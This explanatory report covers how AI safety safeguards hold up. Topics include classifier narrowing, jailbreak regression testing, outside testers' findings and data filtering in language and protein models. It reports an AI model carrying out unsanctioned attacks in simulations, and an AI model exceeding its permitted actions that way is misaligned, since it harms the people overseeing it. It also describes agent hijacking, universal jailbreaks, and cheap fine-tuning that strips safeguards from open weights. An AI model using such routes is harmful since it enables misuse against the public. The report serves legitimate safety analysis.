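At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this so it could release Fable 5 for other uses while it refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version on 7 August. The company had rewritten the rules with advice from inside and outside experts, produced new training data from them, and retrained the classifier.

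In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model than the old one did. Users should now get answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it isn't yet suitable for professional biology research.

The 85% counts all diverted biology questions, including any the classifier correctly diverted. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't say how often. That rate matters because the wide margin also protected against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that slightly misled the original classifier would probably have unlocked only harmless biology. With a narrower margin, the same error could unlock something more dangerous, unless the new classifier is also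 harder to mislead.

### How OpenAI maintains its fixes

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company tests later models against all the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Software engineers call this regression testing and use it to check that a new version doesn't bring back an old fault. This is worthwhile because a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, as Franco found with Fable 5.1.

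Regression tests use a fixed set of attacks, so they provide little evidence about new ones. They can also become too easy to be informative. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, four successive models resist between 99.8% and 100% of a set of known prompt injections. With scores this high, the company can still use the test to detect whether a later model gets worse, but not to measure much improvement.

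OpenAI runs automated searches for new jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it used the results to extend its safeguards and added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, it ran new searches with its latest attacking models. It also trained Astra itself to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

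On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell by a factor of nearly five.

Part of that gain could come from how OpenAI chose the test cases. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against 50 of the same 100 attacks, but only 25 attacks beat both. If a tester keeps only the 50 attacks that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse half. OpenAI doesn't explain how it assembled its cyber tests. If many of the jailbreaks came from earlier testing, they would favour Astra in the same way, and Astra's training may have included similar ones.

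OpenAI's August report describes in more detail a general jailbreak test in which the attacker adapts over several exchanges and the model runs without the classifiers that protect the public product. The two GPT-5.6 models did about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test. The results fit OpenAI's account that GPT-5.6's main improvements were in the surrounding classifiers, while Astra's were in the model.

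No outside organisation appears to have published a check of the 91.5% figure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. UK AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but that test didn't measure how well Astra refuses malicious users.

### Patches that outside testers prompted

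OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two software vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

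Between May and August 2025, UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Some described configuration faults in the product that let harmful material in or out unchecked, and OpenAI corrected these in the software. In other cases, OpenAI trained its classifiers on universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found.

Correcting a configuration error closes the attack route it opened, however the attacker words a request, but retraining a classifier can't guarantee this. UK AISI nevertheless judged that the whole system became substantially stronger. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

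### Why downloaded weights keep their weaknesses

Nobody can patch a copy of a model on someone else's computer without the owner's cooperation. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. An attack discovered years later will work on the old weights just as it would have on the day of release.

The owner also faces no monitoring or account bans. If the model came with a safeguard classifier, the owner can delete it, because it is a separate program. Hiding scores, as providers did to prevent extraction, is pointless when anyone can read the weights.

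Refusal training changes a model's weights, so the owner can't simply delete it, but further training can reverse it. Refusal training seems to change mainly how a model uses its knowledge and to leave most of that knowledge in place, so a small amount of retraining can restore the old behaviour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred training steps or fewer, each one update of the weights on a small batch of text, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

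### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering the text used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. No prompt can get a model to reveal information it never learned, but a user who already has that information can supply it in the prompt.

The filter works in two stages. A program first looks for words associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the documents with little computing. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged.

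They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities appeared unaffected.

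The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards were versions of circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers |
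|---|---|---|
| Retraining on relevant biology | Slowed recovery the most | Failed much sooner |
| Retraining on unrelated text | Held | Quickly failed |
| Putting the missing information in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Retraining and supplying the information | Failed | Failed |

The two methods therefore protect against different attacks, and combining them gave the best results overall. But the combination still failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers also added false biology to the training text, hoping the model would learn wrong answers, but found no convincing benefit.

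Surviving thousands of training steps protects a model less than the number suggests, because each step is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full retraining run against O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50. At that price, a few hundred steps would cost a dollar or two. Filtering makes the attack many times more expensive, but an individual could still afford it. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

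### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, tested filtering on protein language models. Scientists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering is their most common safeguard.

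Earlier work had already raised doubts about filtering training data as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested that safeguard by retraining the model, which restored some of its ability with viruses. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was unclear how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it retraining had restored.

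Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models from scratch. They used ESM-2, a common design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden letters in viral protein sequences but had almost no effect on predictions for other proteins. For predicting the effects of mutations, it made a clear difference only in the two largest models. Each model's score on this task reflects how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average score for viral proteins by 0.124.

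The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much.

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. In the largest model, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers were confident that mutation prediction had become worse. The unfiltered models also predicted hidden letters best in retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there.

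Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The most expensive case, retraining the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The model's performance on other proteins fell only slightly. Even training on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded, recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. In its summary, UK AISI describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

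Recovery cost more in larger models. At the same prices, it cost about $1 for the model with 150 million parameters and about $15 for the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues suggest cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising as it did between the two largest sizes, recovery in a model ten times larger would cost between a few hundred dollars and just over a thousand. This is a rough guess from very few models, but it suggests that cost would be a serious obstacle only for models far larger than these.

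The study may understate or overstate how well filtering works. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, which is already relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. They also trained for less time than the original ESM-2 developers did, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. But they tried only one kind of retraining, and a more efficient attack may exist. None of their tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm.

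Time, skill and data may be bigger obstacles for an attacker than money. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters misuse without blocking it, and notes that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill. The attacker also needs the data that was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families, so the models hadn't simply learned about them from related viruses. Keeping the filtered data private could therefore make filtering more durable, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.
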